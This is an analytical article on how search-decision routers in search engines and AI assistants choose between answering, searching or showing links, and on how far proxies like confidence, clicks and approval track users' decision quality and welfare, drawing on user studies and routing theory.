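# Proxy signals for search-decision routers and how well they track user welfare

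## What a search-decision router chooses and what it can observe

A search-decision router is the part of a search engine or AI assistant that decides, for each request, whether and how to search before responding. It may pass the request straight to a language model, fetch web pages first, show only a list of links, or spend more time on a hard problem. Researchers usually study parts of this job separately, as adaptive retrieval (when to fetch documents), query routing (where to send a request) and model routing (which language model should handle it).

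People mostly search to decide something or to find something out. A good router would therefore pick the option that leaves the user with the best choice or belief available to them, without wasting their time. User decision quality is how good that choice or belief is. User welfare covers decision quality, time and effort, and whatever else the user values on reflection. The router can almost never observe either, so it relies on proxies, which are observable signals used in place of an objective it can't observe. These include the model's confidence, the match between the request and the fetched pages, the delay, clicks, and return visits. How closely they track user welfare is an empirical question, and the answer differs from one proxy to the next.

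### The routes open to one request

Suppose a shopper asks which of two cars would better suit a small delivery business. The response that uses the least compute is a closed-book answer, which a language model gives from memory without consulting any documents. If both cars are well known, that answer may be good enough on load space and fuel consumption. It will be weaker on this month's prices, or on a version released after the language model's training ended.

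The main alternative is retrieval-augmented generation. The system runs a search, adds the most relevant passages from the results to the model's input with the question, and has the model write its answer from them. The shopper gets fresher facts and usually some links to check. But a bad passage, such as a dealer's sales page or a review of the wrong engine version, can spoil an answer that the model would have got right from memory.

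The full menu of routes for her request is longer than those two:

- a closed-book answer;
- an answer from a few passages, which is quick but may leave out insurance or resale value;
- an answer from many passages, which the system gathers through several searches at once (Google's name for this, in Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), is "query fan-out");
- a page of links with no generated text;
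- a generated summary above the links, which Google calls an AI Overview;
- a slower model that does more computation before it answers, an option that OpenAI's model router has been choosing for some ChatGPT requests since 2025;
- a clarifying question, such as how many miles a day the car will cover.

These choices include smaller ones, such as whether to show an AI answer at full length. TecnoAndroid's *Google AI Overview si espandono da sole* reports that Google confirmed in September 2026 that some AI Overviews now open at full length without a click, on topics where its systems rate this as most useful. Google has not published the criteria.

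Sun (2026), in *Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems*, gives a general form that covers the whole menu. A decision point has a set of possible actions A, a context c holding whatever information is at hand, and a decision function δ that maps the context to an action. One common version picks the action with the highest utility:

δ(c) = argmax U(a, c) over all a in F(c), where U(a, c) = R(a, c) − Σₖ λₖCₖ(a, c)

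F(c) is the subset of actions that the constraints allow, such as those that stay within a limit on delay. R is the reward, each Cₖ is a cost such as money or waiting time, and each λₖ is the weight on that cost. For the shopper, R should be how well her purchase turns out. Nobody knows that when the request arrives, so a working system maximises an estimate of it instead.

Sun mainly recommends keeping the signals separate from the rule that acts on them, so that engineers can tell which part failed. In one experiment, a model had to create a calendar event from a request that lacked up to four details, and could either act or ask for clarification. When a small IBM model made this choice implicitly, inside a single prompt, it succeeded in 10% of runs with all four details missing. With an explicit check for completeness and a fixed rule, it succeeded every time. This was a toy task with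 ten runs per scenario, and a calendar event has a checklist of required fields, which a question about cars does not. A repeat on Meta's Llama 3 was more useful. The explicit version succeeded in only 75% of runs with one detail missing. In the main failures, the check and the rule had both worked, but the module that wrote the clarifying question asked for something the user had already supplied.

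### When each signal arrives

A signal can only steer a request if it exists before the system has to act. The table sets out the usual order.

| Stage | Signals | Use for the request in hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before routing | Wording of the request, reader confidence, latency budget | Choice of the first route |
| After retrieval | Retrieval scores | Whether to answer from the passages, search again or fall back on another route |
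| After the response | Clicks, time spent, ratings | None for that response |
| Weeks later | Return visits | None |

The query's wording is available without extra computation and is often informative, since a bare website name calls for a link and a long comparative question usually does not. Reader confidence is a score for the language model's certainty about its closed-book answer, where "reader" is the usual term for the model that reads the question and any passages. Computing this score takes some computation because the model generally has to do at least part of the work of answering first. The latency budget is the longest delay, or the longest average delay, that the operator allows before a response, and it is set in advance.

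Retrieval scores measure how well the fetched passages match the request. They are available only after a search has run, so the router can't use them to decide whether to run that search, but it can use them to decide what to do next. Routing is therefore often a sequence of decisions in which the system searches, inspects the results, and chooses again with more information.

Clicks, reading time and ratings come too late to change the response that produced them, so they are used to train the policy (the rule that maps signals to routes) or to evaluate it afterwards. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews are tested and removed based on engagement* reports a CNN interview in which Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, described one such use. He said Google's system tests AI Overviews on a type of question, stops showing them if people don't engage, and applies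 the result to similar queries. Search Engine Journal's *Google: AI Overviews Show Less When Users Don't Engage* adds his example of people who search for an athlete's name, who wanted photographs, biographical details and social media links and ignored the Overview.

The shopper's own clicks don't affect the page in front of her, but the clicks of people who asked similar things before her helped set the rule that produced it. That rule reflects an average over a class of queries, so if most of those people were choosing a family car, it will fit their needs better than those of someone who has to load parcels forty times a day. A misleading click measure can skew the choice of route for every query of that type, whereas a misleading confidence score spoils one answer.

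Some signals take longer to observe. In a 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company gauges satisfaction through sessions, bounce rates (how often visitors leave at once) and return visits. A return visit next month reflects everything the person did on Google in between, so it is hard to attribute to one routing decision.

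### Why the user's decision stays hidden

In *The Evolution of Digital Search*, Rothschild, Immorlica and colleagues (2026) point out that people typically make the actual decision off the search platform, while clicks, reading time and purchases after a click describe outcomes within the system. The car shopper, for example, reads, visits a dealer, perhaps talks to her accountant, signs a lease three weeks later, and finds out in the winter whether the boot opening is too narrow. They expect this to change as people hand whole tasks to AI agents that book and buy for them. An agent's purchase would at least leave a record, but the record would not show whether the car suited the business.

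Even a complete record of her choice would be hard to grade. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Spotify, classifies choices by how well their outcomes can be checked against objective criteria. Software can confirm that a battery has the right voltage, but not that a novel will move its reader. The paper also points out that people often construct their preferences while looking at the options, so there may be no fixed preference to compare the choice with. The car question is partly checkable. Software can check price and load volume, but how to weigh comfort against running costs is up to her, and she may not have decided when she types the question.

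Sources can disagree even about a smaller purchase. In the same 2026 interview, the journalist Nilay Patel showed Pichai a live search for the best Chromebook, an inexpensive kind of laptop. According to Search Engine Journal, the AI Overview confidently recommended one answer, and results from Reddit and the New York Times below it each gave a different one. Pichai conceded that the Overview was "more opinionated than it should be" for that query. No answer key could have shown which of the three answers served the buyer best. Such queries are not rare for the router, since Google's advertising documentation, as PPC Land summarises it, describes the queries that trigger Overviews as those with no single right answer.

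Even if every purchase came with a reliable grade, the system would record only the result of the route it took. Suppose the shopper reads a generated summary, buys the smaller car and is happy with it. The links might have led her to the same car, in which case the summary only saved her some time, or to a better one, in which case it harmed her. A company can partly address this by assigning routes at random and comparing average outcomes between groups, but this gives only an average effect for a type of request, and it still requires an outcome the company can measure. Learning from past traffic is also limited, because once a system stops showing summaries for a class of queries, it stops collecting evidence on how people would respond to them, unless it keeps showing a few.

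### Google's AI Overviews as routing at scale

The most widely used router of this kind decides whether a Google results page opens with an AI Overview. In its 2025 document, Google says the Overview should add benefit beyond what people might already get from Search, and that the company should have high confidence in the quality of the response. Only the first condition compares the Overview with ordinary search results, so an excellent summary can meet the second and fail the first if the top link was just as good. The document includes no threshold for confidence and no measure of added benefit.

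Some of the policy is unrelated to estimated benefit to the individual user. Google says that it tries to keep Overviews off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, that they may not appear for breaking news, and that it limits them on odd queries with little reliable material on the web. When AI Mode, its more conversational search product, launched in 2025, it also generally fell back to ordinary web results if confidence in the generated response was not high.

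In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) measured Google's policy from outside the company. In late 2024 they ran 11,372 real search queries from public collections in the seven countries where, by their account, Google then offered AI Overviews. In 2025 they repeated the same queries in 243 countries. They count about 24,000 queries and 2.8 million results in total. Because the queries were identical, a change in the share with an Overview reflects a change at Google, not in how people search.

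That share rose from 42% to 67% in the United States, and by late 2025 Overviews appeared in 229 countries. Worldwide in 2025, questions brought up an Overview 60% of the time, statements 37%, and navigational searches (those aimed at a particular website) 12%. By topic, the rate was 65% for general knowledge, 58% for health and 13% for shopping. But the strongest predictor that year was the country. Most countries with the feature had rates between 55% and 70%, while Iceland's was 7.4%. Icelanders are unlikely to benefit so much less from a summary, so decisions about where to launch probably explain more of that gap than any signal about the user.

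The Covid queries also suggest a deliberate change of rule. Overviews appeared on 1% of them in 2024 and 66% in 2025, a large jump, although the category contained only 74 queries. Aral and colleagues infer that the cause was the change of US administration in January 2025 and the new administration's reversal of policy on online misinformation. They describe the change as happening almost overnight, but they measured nothing between late 2024 and the end of August 2025, so they cannot date it from their data.

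The study also found that the Overviews contained less varied information than the ordinary results and cited fewer sources with a high credibility rating. The method nearly guarantees the first finding, because it compared the sentences of a single summary with snippets from many separate pages. The second finding relies on ratings that cover only about a fifth of the websites involved.

Two thirds of the sample were questions, so 67% is not the share of all American searches that received an Overview, and trackers that use other samples get very different numbers. Google has also changed its policy since the study, switching Overviews on in France, one of the study's notable exclusions, in July 2026. Navigational searches, which rarely received Overviews before, now receive them more often. The search-analytics firm Ahrefs searched for the names of 100 global brands and found an Overview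 on five of 98 usable results on July 1, 2026, and on 63 of 100 by September 30, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Overviews Have Spread To Most Big-Brand Searches*. Semrush, another such firm, put the overall share at about 48% in late July, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Daily Search Forum Recap* (2026), and at over 80% that autumn, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Over 80% Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews*, which also cites a lower count of 62% from seoClarity. These figures come from vendors' samples of results pages, not logs of what people searched for, but they fit poorly with Google's *AI features and your website*, a guide for site owners that in a copy from May 2026 still said Overviews "often don't trigger".

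The most relevant figure for the shopper with her two cars comes from half a million mostly commercial prompts that the firm Peec AI sampled in April 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Data Looks Different For Commercial Queries* reports that Overviews appeared on 88.5% of the prompts typical of people comparing products. The figure for shopping in Aral and colleagues' data was only 13%, partly because the data were collected months earlier and probably also because the sample drew on Amazon-style product searches, where people tend to type a product's name rather than a question about it.

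## User decision quality and how it has been measured

An AI Overview is worth showing to the shopper with her two cars if it leaves her better off than the links alone would. Checking this requires a definition of "better off" that is measurable in principle. A few research teams have tried to measure it, mostly with tasks much more clear-cut than hers.

### Two definitions

Let v(a) be how much option a is worth to the user, on reflection and with the facts about it in hand. User decision quality compares the option she chose with the best one available to her. The simplest way to write this is as a loss:

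loss = v(best available option) − v(chosen option)

A loss of zero means the decision was perfect. "Available" covers any option she could have found and afforded, including ones the system never showed her, so a router can cause a loss by leaving out the right car.

User welfare also charges for the search itself:

welfare = v(chosen option) − cost of time − cost of effort + anything else she values

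Welfare can also include privacy or the pleasure of reading about cars. Welfare and decision quality can rank two routes differently. Suppose a user is choosing between two cars to lease. The better car is worth $600 more to her over the lease, and she values her time at $20 an hour, though this value is hard to estimate in practice. A summary takes ten minutes and leads her to the better car 80% of the time. The links take two hours and do so 95% of the time. On average, the summary costs her about $123, including $120 from sometimes choosing the worse car, and the links cost her $70. If the cars differ by only $100, the totals become $23 and $45. The summary is then better for her welfare, although the links still lead to better decisions.

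Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, work out a version of this trade-off for a shopping assistant. They represent the user's tastes and each product as arrows of length one in a space with d dimensions, roughly one per feature. A product's value to her is the dot product of the two arrows, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an unrelated product. She sends a message about her tastes, the assistant replies with a menu of n products, and she picks the best. Her expected payoff is:

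E[ maxᵢ ⟨h, θᵢ⟩ − λₛ log n − λ꜀ D(q‖p) ]

The first term is the value of the best item on the menu, where h stands for her tastes and θᵢ for the i-th product. The second is the effort of looking through the menu, which rises with its length. The third is the effort of explaining herself, where p and q are the assistant's beliefs about her tastes before and after the message, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the message changed them. The weights λₛ and λ꜀ set how heavily each kind of effort counts against the item's value.

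In this model, explaining and browsing partly substitute for each other, so it also describes the router's choice between asking a clarifying question and showing a longer list. Dong and colleagues expect a generative model, by default, to draw its suggestions straight from its updated beliefs. With such an assistant, when the effort required falls within a certain range, the user does best to describe some of her tastes and choose from several products. If explaining takes too much effort, she should skip it and browse. A better-tuned assistant gives her message extra weight when it picks products. With that assistant and many features, she should either only explain or only browse, whichever takes less effort. In their example with 15 features, the ideal menu has 15 items, although the exponent they quote would give nine.

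The model assumes that the user always finds the best item on the menu. This rules out the main failure observed in the experiments below, in which people had the right option in front of them and rejected it because of a false statement.

### Four measurements that are easier to make

Decision quality depends on what the user does with an answer, so an accurate answer can still lead to a bad choice. A summary may correctly give a car's load space with the rear seats up, but a shopper may mistake this for the space with the seats folded and choose the wrong car. An inaccurate answer can also lead to a good choice, since one that understates the load space of two cars by a fifth each still ranks them correctly.

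Satisfaction is how pleased a user is. If she is choosing between two cars, a fluent, friendly recommendation of the smaller one can please her even if it misleads her, and she may always stay pleased if she never drives the other car.

Confidence is how sure a user is of her choice. She could become more confident after reading three reviews that all copied one manufacturer's figure, even though the second and third gave her no new evidence. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment on spotting fabrications in text from language models. People who ran their own searches became more confident in their accuracy ratings for every type of content, but search results that an AI had looked up helped people catch fabrications about as well as searching for themselves did.

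Engagement, meaning observable use, is ambiguous even in principle. A dozen clicks may mean that a shopper is comparing carefully, or that the first eleven pages were useless. If the clicks took an hour, that time counts against her welfare unless she enjoyed it.

### Five pairs of cars

The most direct measurement of decision quality comes from a Microsoft Research study whose task resembles the shopper's. For *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They asked each participant to imagine running an urban delivery service and to choose the better SUV from each of five pairs. The instructions defined the better SUV as the one with more cargo space per unit of length when all the rear seats were folded down, so every pair had a right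 answer and participants knew the criterion.

Each participant got one of two tools at random. One was a plain search engine that returned links from Microsoft's Bing. The other ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old, and had no memory of earlier queries. The researchers don't describe this tool fetching web pages, so the experiment in effect compared closed-book answers with a page of links.

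The first four pairs came at random from eight popular models. The fifth was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. The researchers chose it because the tool tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which is much smaller than with the seats folded down.

| Measure | Links | GPT-3.5 tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per choice | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per choice | 2.5 | 1.9 |
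| Complexity of queries (out of 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Rating of the experience (1 to 5) | 3.10 | 4.41 |
| Right choices, first four pairs | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Right choices, 4Runner pair | 93% | 47% |

The complexity score counts the vehicles, measurements and calculations in a query. The difference in accuracy on the first four pairs is well within what chance would produce, so the tool halved the time there with no visible loss of accuracy. More than half of the tool's users chose the wrong car on the 4Runner pair, but the two groups rated their tools as equally reliable.

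According to the query logs, 30 of the 51 people with the GPT-3.5 tool asked a single question about the last pair. The tool gave 23 of them the wrong answer and seven the right one, and all 30 followed it. Most of the 23 had pasted in the task's instructions, while the seven had used their own wording. The 11 people who asked four or more questions got correct figures throughout and chose correctly. Nobody who saw the implausibly small cargo space asked about it again. Most of these users followed the tool's answer directly, so its accuracy determined the quality of their decisions.

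A total score over the five pairs would be misleading, because the researchers chose to make one pair in five a trap, while the share a router faces depends on its traffic. If that share is 5% and the routine pairs are treated as a tie, then over 100 choices the tool would save about 180 minutes and cause 2.3 extra mistakes, or one extra mistake for every 78 minutes saved. That is probably a bad trade when choosing a delivery van and a good one when choosing a phone case. The experiment also scores every mistake alike, although by the definition above, picking the wrong one of two nearly identical cars does the user almost no harm.

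The web has many pages comparing popular pairs of cars, which gave links an advantage they would lack for many other questions. Participants earned a flat $4 however well they chose, so they had little reason to double-check.

A revised version of the paper appeared in 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, but nobody seems to have repeated the car task with a language model from 2025 or 2026. A current assistant would probably look up the 4Runner's specifications, so the 47% is a poor guide to today's error rates. The habit of accepting the first answer is more likely to have lasted, since it comes from the users.

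### Flagging doubtful numbers

In a follow-up experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to change that habit. They gave 120 people a tool that ran on GPT-3, an even older model, which they chose because it exposed the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) it produced. One group saw plain text. Another saw a measurement highlighted in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. A third group saw the red highlights plus green ones on measurements above 50%. There were three pairs of cars this time, and the tool again tended to err on the last pair.

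On that pair, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red and 58% of those who saw both colours. The improvement came mostly from checking. The plain-text group averaged 2.2 queries for the last pair, while the red-only group averaged 3.0 and the two-colour group 3.6.

The set-up favoured the highlights. The researchers gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first one on the last pair, so anyone who asked again was very likely to get a correct answer. They also arranged for the errors to come with low probabilities, but a model's probabilities may not track its mistakes that well in ordinary use. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw highlights chose the wrong car.

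Average ratings of the experience fell as accuracy rose, from 4.2 for plain text to 3.9 for red only and 3.7 for both colours. These differences could be due to chance. Still, a company choosing among the three designs by ratings would have had no reason to add the highlights.

### A false overview on a health question

Bink, Risius and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell Me?*, found the same readiness to accept answers from a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each of their 261 participants searched for the answer to one of three yes-or-no questions: whether antioxidants help female subfertility (no), whether melatonin helps with jet lag (yes), and whether traction helps lower back pain (no). The correct answers, shown in parentheses, come from Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence from medical trials.

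One group saw ordinary links. A second saw links with an AI-generated overview on top. The third also had a "copilot", a chatbot that coached people in judging sources and declined to answer the medical question. The researchers had instructed the overview's model to give the wrong answer whenever someone asked the medical question directly.

With links alone, 65.9% of people answered correctly. With the false overview, 43.2% did, which is below the 50% expected from a coin toss. The overview therefore lowered accuracy by about 23 percentage points but barely changed confidence, which averaged 5.33 on a seven-point scale with links alone and 5.27 with the overview. No group saw a truthful overview, so the experiment measures only the harm this route can do, not its average gain.

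The harm was probably uneven across the questions. Across all groups, 89.4% of people answered the melatonin question correctly, even though two of the three groups were liable to see a false "no". Only 41.7% answered the antioxidants question correctly, and 32.6% the traction question. People seem to have favoured "yes" answers. Search results that contained only a "yes" were about twice as common as those with only a "no", but they received 96.9% of the first clicks on either kind. A false overview may do far more harm when it agrees with this tendency than when it contradicts it.

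The copilot group scored 52.2%. Bink and colleagues describe this as matching the links-only group because the 14-point gap missed their strict threshold for statistical significance. With around 90 people in each group, this is weak evidence of a match. The copilot would have scored very well on engagement, since 97% of its group used it, averaging more than five exchanges. But those conversations seem to have replaced reading. Only 42.4% of the copilot group opened any search result, compared with 85.2% of the links-only group. Across the whole experiment, people who opened at least one result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none, though this may be because careful people open more pages.

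### Experts as judges

Most purchases have no equivalent of a Cochrane review to establish which choice is best, so Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *When more is less*, had experts decide what a good choice was. Students at a Chinese university simulated buying a keyboard on the shopping site Jingdong or car tyres on its rival Taobao. The first group used freshly wiped computers, so the site had little information to base recommendations on. The second group used the same computers with the first group's browsing history still on them. The third group used wiped computers but logged into their own accounts.

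For each product, nine experts agreed on criteria by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see each other's views and answer again. The keyboard panel consisted of sellers, long-term professional users such as programmers, and e-sports fans. The tyre panel came from the car trade and gave safety 44% of the weight, quality 30% and comfort 26%. The experts then scored every product a student had chosen.

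Students on the wiped machines chose better products by this standard. Chen and colleagues compared students who had sat at the same computer. The first batch's keyboards outscored the second batch's in 23 of 28 comparisons and the third's in 19 of 28. The first batch's tyres outscored the second's in 24 of 32 comparisons and the third's in 27 of 32. These counts don't show how much worse the other products were. The 19 of 28 result is also weak evidence, since a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eleven.

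Their explanation is that recommendations trap people in an "information cocoon", a narrow set of products that match what they have already looked at. The Taobao data don't fit this explanation well. One of their two measures of narrowness was entropy, which is higher when a student spreads browsing time over more products. The first and second batches tied exactly on entropy, yet the first batch chose better tyres in three quarters of the comparisons. The difference may have had another cause, such as the second batch getting recommendations based on a stranger's browsing.

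Studies of this kind are rare. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 articles, including this one, and sorted them by nine types of outcome. These include the volume and diversity of what people consume, but not the quality of their decisions.

### Whose right answer?

The keyboard experts in the Chinese study dropped "portable and foldable" from their criteria, so a student who chose a small keyboard to carry between lectures got no credit for its size. Scores could therefore have fallen even if recommendations had helped more students find keyboards they liked. The same problem can arise in any experiment that scores choices against a predetermined right answer, because the answer the researcher considers right may not be the best one for the user.

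Experimenters can avoid this problem by stating the goal in advance. In the car experiment, a participant who picked the prettier SUV had failed at the assigned task, whatever her own taste in cars. The health questions avoid the problem by asking about a fact. This is a fair defence of both experiments, but it limits what they can show. Participants pursued an assigned goal for a few minutes, and nobody had to live with the car they chose. The instructions also specified which features mattered, which real shoppers have to decide for themselves.

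The same pressure affects the choice of products. *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on where shopping pages should place AI summaries, used a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags, partly to keep personal preferences out of the results. An answer key is easiest to defend for products like these, on which tastes differ least.

Another approach is to let users set the value themselves. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked residents of New York and New Jersey to choose from several thousand real events in New York City, with a chance of winning tickets to the one they picked. They then measured how much each person valued that event using the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism. In its standard form, a person names the most she would pay, a price is drawn at random, and she buys at that price only if it doesn't exceed her maximum. Her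 best strategy is to state her true maximum, because she may miss a purchase she wanted if she goes lower and overpay if she goes higher.

Participants who had only a chatbot valued their chosen events least. Those who had date and type filters and an AI-powered search box valued theirs about 22% more, and did about as well as people with the same filters and an ordinary search box. The chat-only group also spent 26% more time and gave lower ratings. Without a visible menu, they asked for events they guessed were available, often wrongly, and tended to settle for one of the first suggestions. People looking for a particular artist or team did just as well with chat, so it was those browsing who did worse. Allu and Kagan ran the chatbot on GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and found no significant difference between the models.

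The event experiment differed from the car experiment in that the task was a matter of taste and the alternative to chat was a set of filters for a fixed catalogue. Still, there is reason for caution about using time as a measure of quality, because the slower tool led to better decisions on the 4Runner pair but worse choices of event.

Valuations measure what a person expects from the event she chose, before she attends it, and they don't compare it with the best event she missed. Someone who believed a false description would bid as if it were true, so this method could fail to detect the kind of error that the 4Runner pair exposed.

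Allu and Kagan found that valuations and satisfaction surveys agreed on most measures, and they conclude that platforms can evaluate such tools from surveys alone. That is plausible for concerts, where users are the best judges of what appeals to them. Relying on surveys would have failed in the car experiment, where people didn't check the cargo space and gave much higher ratings to the tool that had misled more than half of them about it.

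## When a proxy can guide routing

A router that learned from the ratings in the car experiment would have sent every pair to the GPT-3.5 tool, including the 4Runner pair. The ratings may well have fairly recorded how pleasant each tool was to use. But a router needs a signal that shows which route will help more with a given request, and a measure of how well things went may not show that.

### Level and gain

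Suppose one user asks for the height of a van and will make a good decision 95% of the time, whether the system searches or answers from memory. Another user asks which of two vans to lease and will make a good decision 50% of the time after a direct answer and 80% of the time after a search. Searching adds nothing for the first request and 30 percentage points for the second. A router that searched where the success rate after a direct answer was lowest would handle both requests correctly.

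Routing by level fails when someone asks which van will hold its value better over ten years. If nobody can know, users might decide well 40% of the time whether or not the router searches. A router that goes by level would search for this request first because its level is the lowest of the three, even though searching would not help.

In *Know Before You Fetch*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) express the point as an identity. Let Y_a(q) be 1 if route a answers request q correctly and 0 otherwise, and define Y_b(q) the same way for route b. The gain of route a over route b is D(q) = Y_a(q) − Y_b(q). They score answers against stored correct ones, but the algebra holds for any outcome, including the quality of users' decisions.

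A gate is a router with two routes. It sends a set S of requests to a and the rest to b. Every request gets b's outcome, plus the gain if the gate sends it to a, so the average outcome is:

gate = E[Y_b] + E[1_S · D]

Here 1_S is 1 for requests in S and 0 for the others. Now take a random mixture, which sends the same share p of requests to a but picks them by lottery:

mixture = E[Y_b] + p · E[D]

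Since p is the average of 1_S, subtracting gives:

gate − mixture = E[1_S · D] − E[1_S] · E[D] = Cov(1_S, D)

This covariance equals p(1 − p) times the amount by which the average gain among requests that the gate sends to a exceeds the average gain among the rest. A signal that predicts Y_b perfectly therefore improves routing only if it also separates large gains from small ones. Rescaling a signal to match true probabilities does not improve routing if the gate uses a cut-off tuned on past data, because the requests stay in the same order.

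The random mixture is the right baseline because it uses the more resource-intensive route as often as the router does. Researchers usually compare adaptive systems with one that retrieves a large amount for every request, but a system that retrieves a smaller fixed amount might also beat that one.

### The most a perfect router could add

Dong, Qin and Shah also prove a limit on what any signal can achieve when the system can afford to search for every request. Call the rescue rate ρ⁺ (the share of requests where searching turns a wrong answer into a right one) and the harm rate ρ⁻ (the share where it does the reverse). A perfect router is right whenever at least one route is right. Those requests are the ones that the model gets right from memory plus the rescues. They are also the ones it gets right after a search plus the harms:

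perfect router = E[Y₀] + ρ⁺ = E[Y₁] + ρ⁻

Y₀ and Y₁ are the outcomes without and with a search. The best fixed policy scores whichever of E[Y₀] and E[Y₁] is larger, and subtracting it leaves the smaller of the two rates:

perfect router − best fixed policy = min(ρ⁺, ρ⁻)

If the model is right 70% of the time from memory, and searching corrects 12% of all answers and spoils 5%, then always searching scores 77% and a perfect router scores 82%. No signal can improve on always searching by more than those five points. If searching never did harm, always searching would match a perfect router, and routing could only save time and money. When outcomes vary by degree, as with the dollar value of a lease, the most a router can gain over the better of always searching and never searching is the smaller of the average improvement and the average damage from searching, each averaged over all questions.

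The limit doesn't apply to a system with a tight search budget. Suppose searching rescues 20% of answers and harms none, but the system can search for only a tenth of requests. Choosing those requests at random would gain two percentage points and a perfect router would gain ten, even though the smaller of the two rates, and therefore the limit, is zero. In half of the settings that Dong, Qin and Shah tested with such a budget, the actual gain exceeded the limit that applies when searching is unrestricted.

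Measured rescue and harm rates can also mislead because some apparent rescues are luck. If independent coin tosses decided whether each route succeeded, a quarter of requests would count as rescues and a quarter as harms, suggesting a 25-point gain that no signal could capture. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much the same problem with web agents, programs that operate websites for a user, in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*. Their agents could read a page as text, as a screenshot, or in various combinations. In the setting they repeated in full, rerunning the same agent in the same mode changed the outcome of 12–14% of tasks. The second run raised the share of tasks solved at least once by 4.9 to 7.6 points. Adding a run in the best different mode instead raised it by only 2.0 to 7.1 points across their settings.

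None of the five routing policies that Wei and colleagues tested robustly beat a single well-chosen mode. The agents failed most tasks, which left few successes for a router to learn from, and Wei and colleagues expect stronger agents to change the result. Anyone estimating rescue and harm rates should still run each route more than once.

### An approval rate that picks the wrong route

A hypothetical system handles 10,000 requests, of which 8,000 are lookups, such as the height of a van, and 2,000 are comparisons. Approval is the share of users who press a thumbs-up button. Users press it slightly less often after a search, perhaps because they had to wait.

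| | Lookups (8,000) | Comparisons (2,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good decisions after a direct answer | 95% | 50% |
| Good decisions after a search | 95% | 80% |
| Approval after a direct answer | 90% | 85% |
| Approval after a search | 85% | 80% |

A router that maximises approval never searches here, because direct answers receive five points more approval than searches for both types of request. Approval can look like a sensible proxy because, on either route, it is higher for lookups, where people also make better decisions.

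| Policy | Approvals | Good decisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer for everything | 8,900 | 8,600 |
| Search for comparisons only | 8,800 | 9,200 |
| Search for 2,000 requests at random | 8,800 | 8,720 |
| Search for everything | 8,400 | 9,200 |

Maximising approval gains 100 thumbs-up but loses 600 good decisions. The two middle rows are stronger evidence against approval as a proxy. Both policies search 2,000 times and receive the same approval, although the one that picks the right requests produces 480 more good decisions. The gain in approval is the same for every request, so its covariance with any choice of requests is zero.

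Searching for every request also yields 9,200 good decisions. The ideal router therefore saves 8,000 searches but doesn't increase the number of good decisions, as we would expect from the limit above for a route that makes neither type of request worse.

The same approval data could have produced the right policy. An engineer who looked only at direct answers would see that comparisons had lower approval and might send them to search. This works because the requests with low approval happen to be the ones that search improves. If the requests also included 1,000 unanswerable questions about resale value, with 60% approval on either route, her rule would use the first 1,000 searches on those.

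### The surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem. Trials that wait for deaths can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, an earlier outcome that is expected to predict the one they care about. For example, patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die of heart disease, so doctors once prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular heartbeats. The drugs suppressed them, but later trials found that the drugs increased deaths.

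Statisticians use the term "surrogate paradox" for cases where a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. According to *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), this can happen even when the surrogate's average causal effect on the outcome is positive. An average can hide which people are affected.

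Suppose a new results page adds three minutes of reading for half of all users, who get lost in the detail and lose one point of decision quality per extra minute. It removes one minute for the other half, who would have gained three points from that minute. Every user ends up three points worse off, even though the page adds a minute of reading on average and an extra minute of reading adds a point of quality on average.

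*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) points out that a treatment can harm someone even if it improves the proxy for every individual and a better proxy improves every individual's outcome. This can happen when the treatment also affects the outcome by another path. A summary might make the fuel figures clearer to every reader, and clearer figures might help all of them, but the summary could still hurt readers if it left out an insurance cost that was decisive for them.

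Even a proxy that correlates very strongly with decision quality can favour the worse route. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) considers surrogates that correlate perfectly with the true outcome within each group of a randomised trial. Suppose a decision-quality score always equals confidence for people who see links, and confidence minus 20 for people who see a summary. If the summary raises average confidence by 10 points, it lowers average decision quality by 10. In the invented approval rates, too, higher approval goes with better decisions within each route, but moving a comparison from search to a direct answer raises approval and makes the decision worse.

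A correlation in a company's logs is therefore weak evidence that a proxy can guide the choice between routes. The company needs to know how changing the route affects both the proxy and the decision, which usually means assigning some requests to routes at random.

### Five kinds of divergence

Noise is the easiest kind of error to deal with. A user might press the wrong button, or give a thumbs-up because she is in a good mood. If such errors are equally likely on both routes, they roughly cancel out over enough requests.

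If a signal measures the system, collecting more data won't make it measure how well the user is served. The reader model's confidence and retrieval scores both have this limit, since a shopper can misread a figure that the model was right to be certain of.

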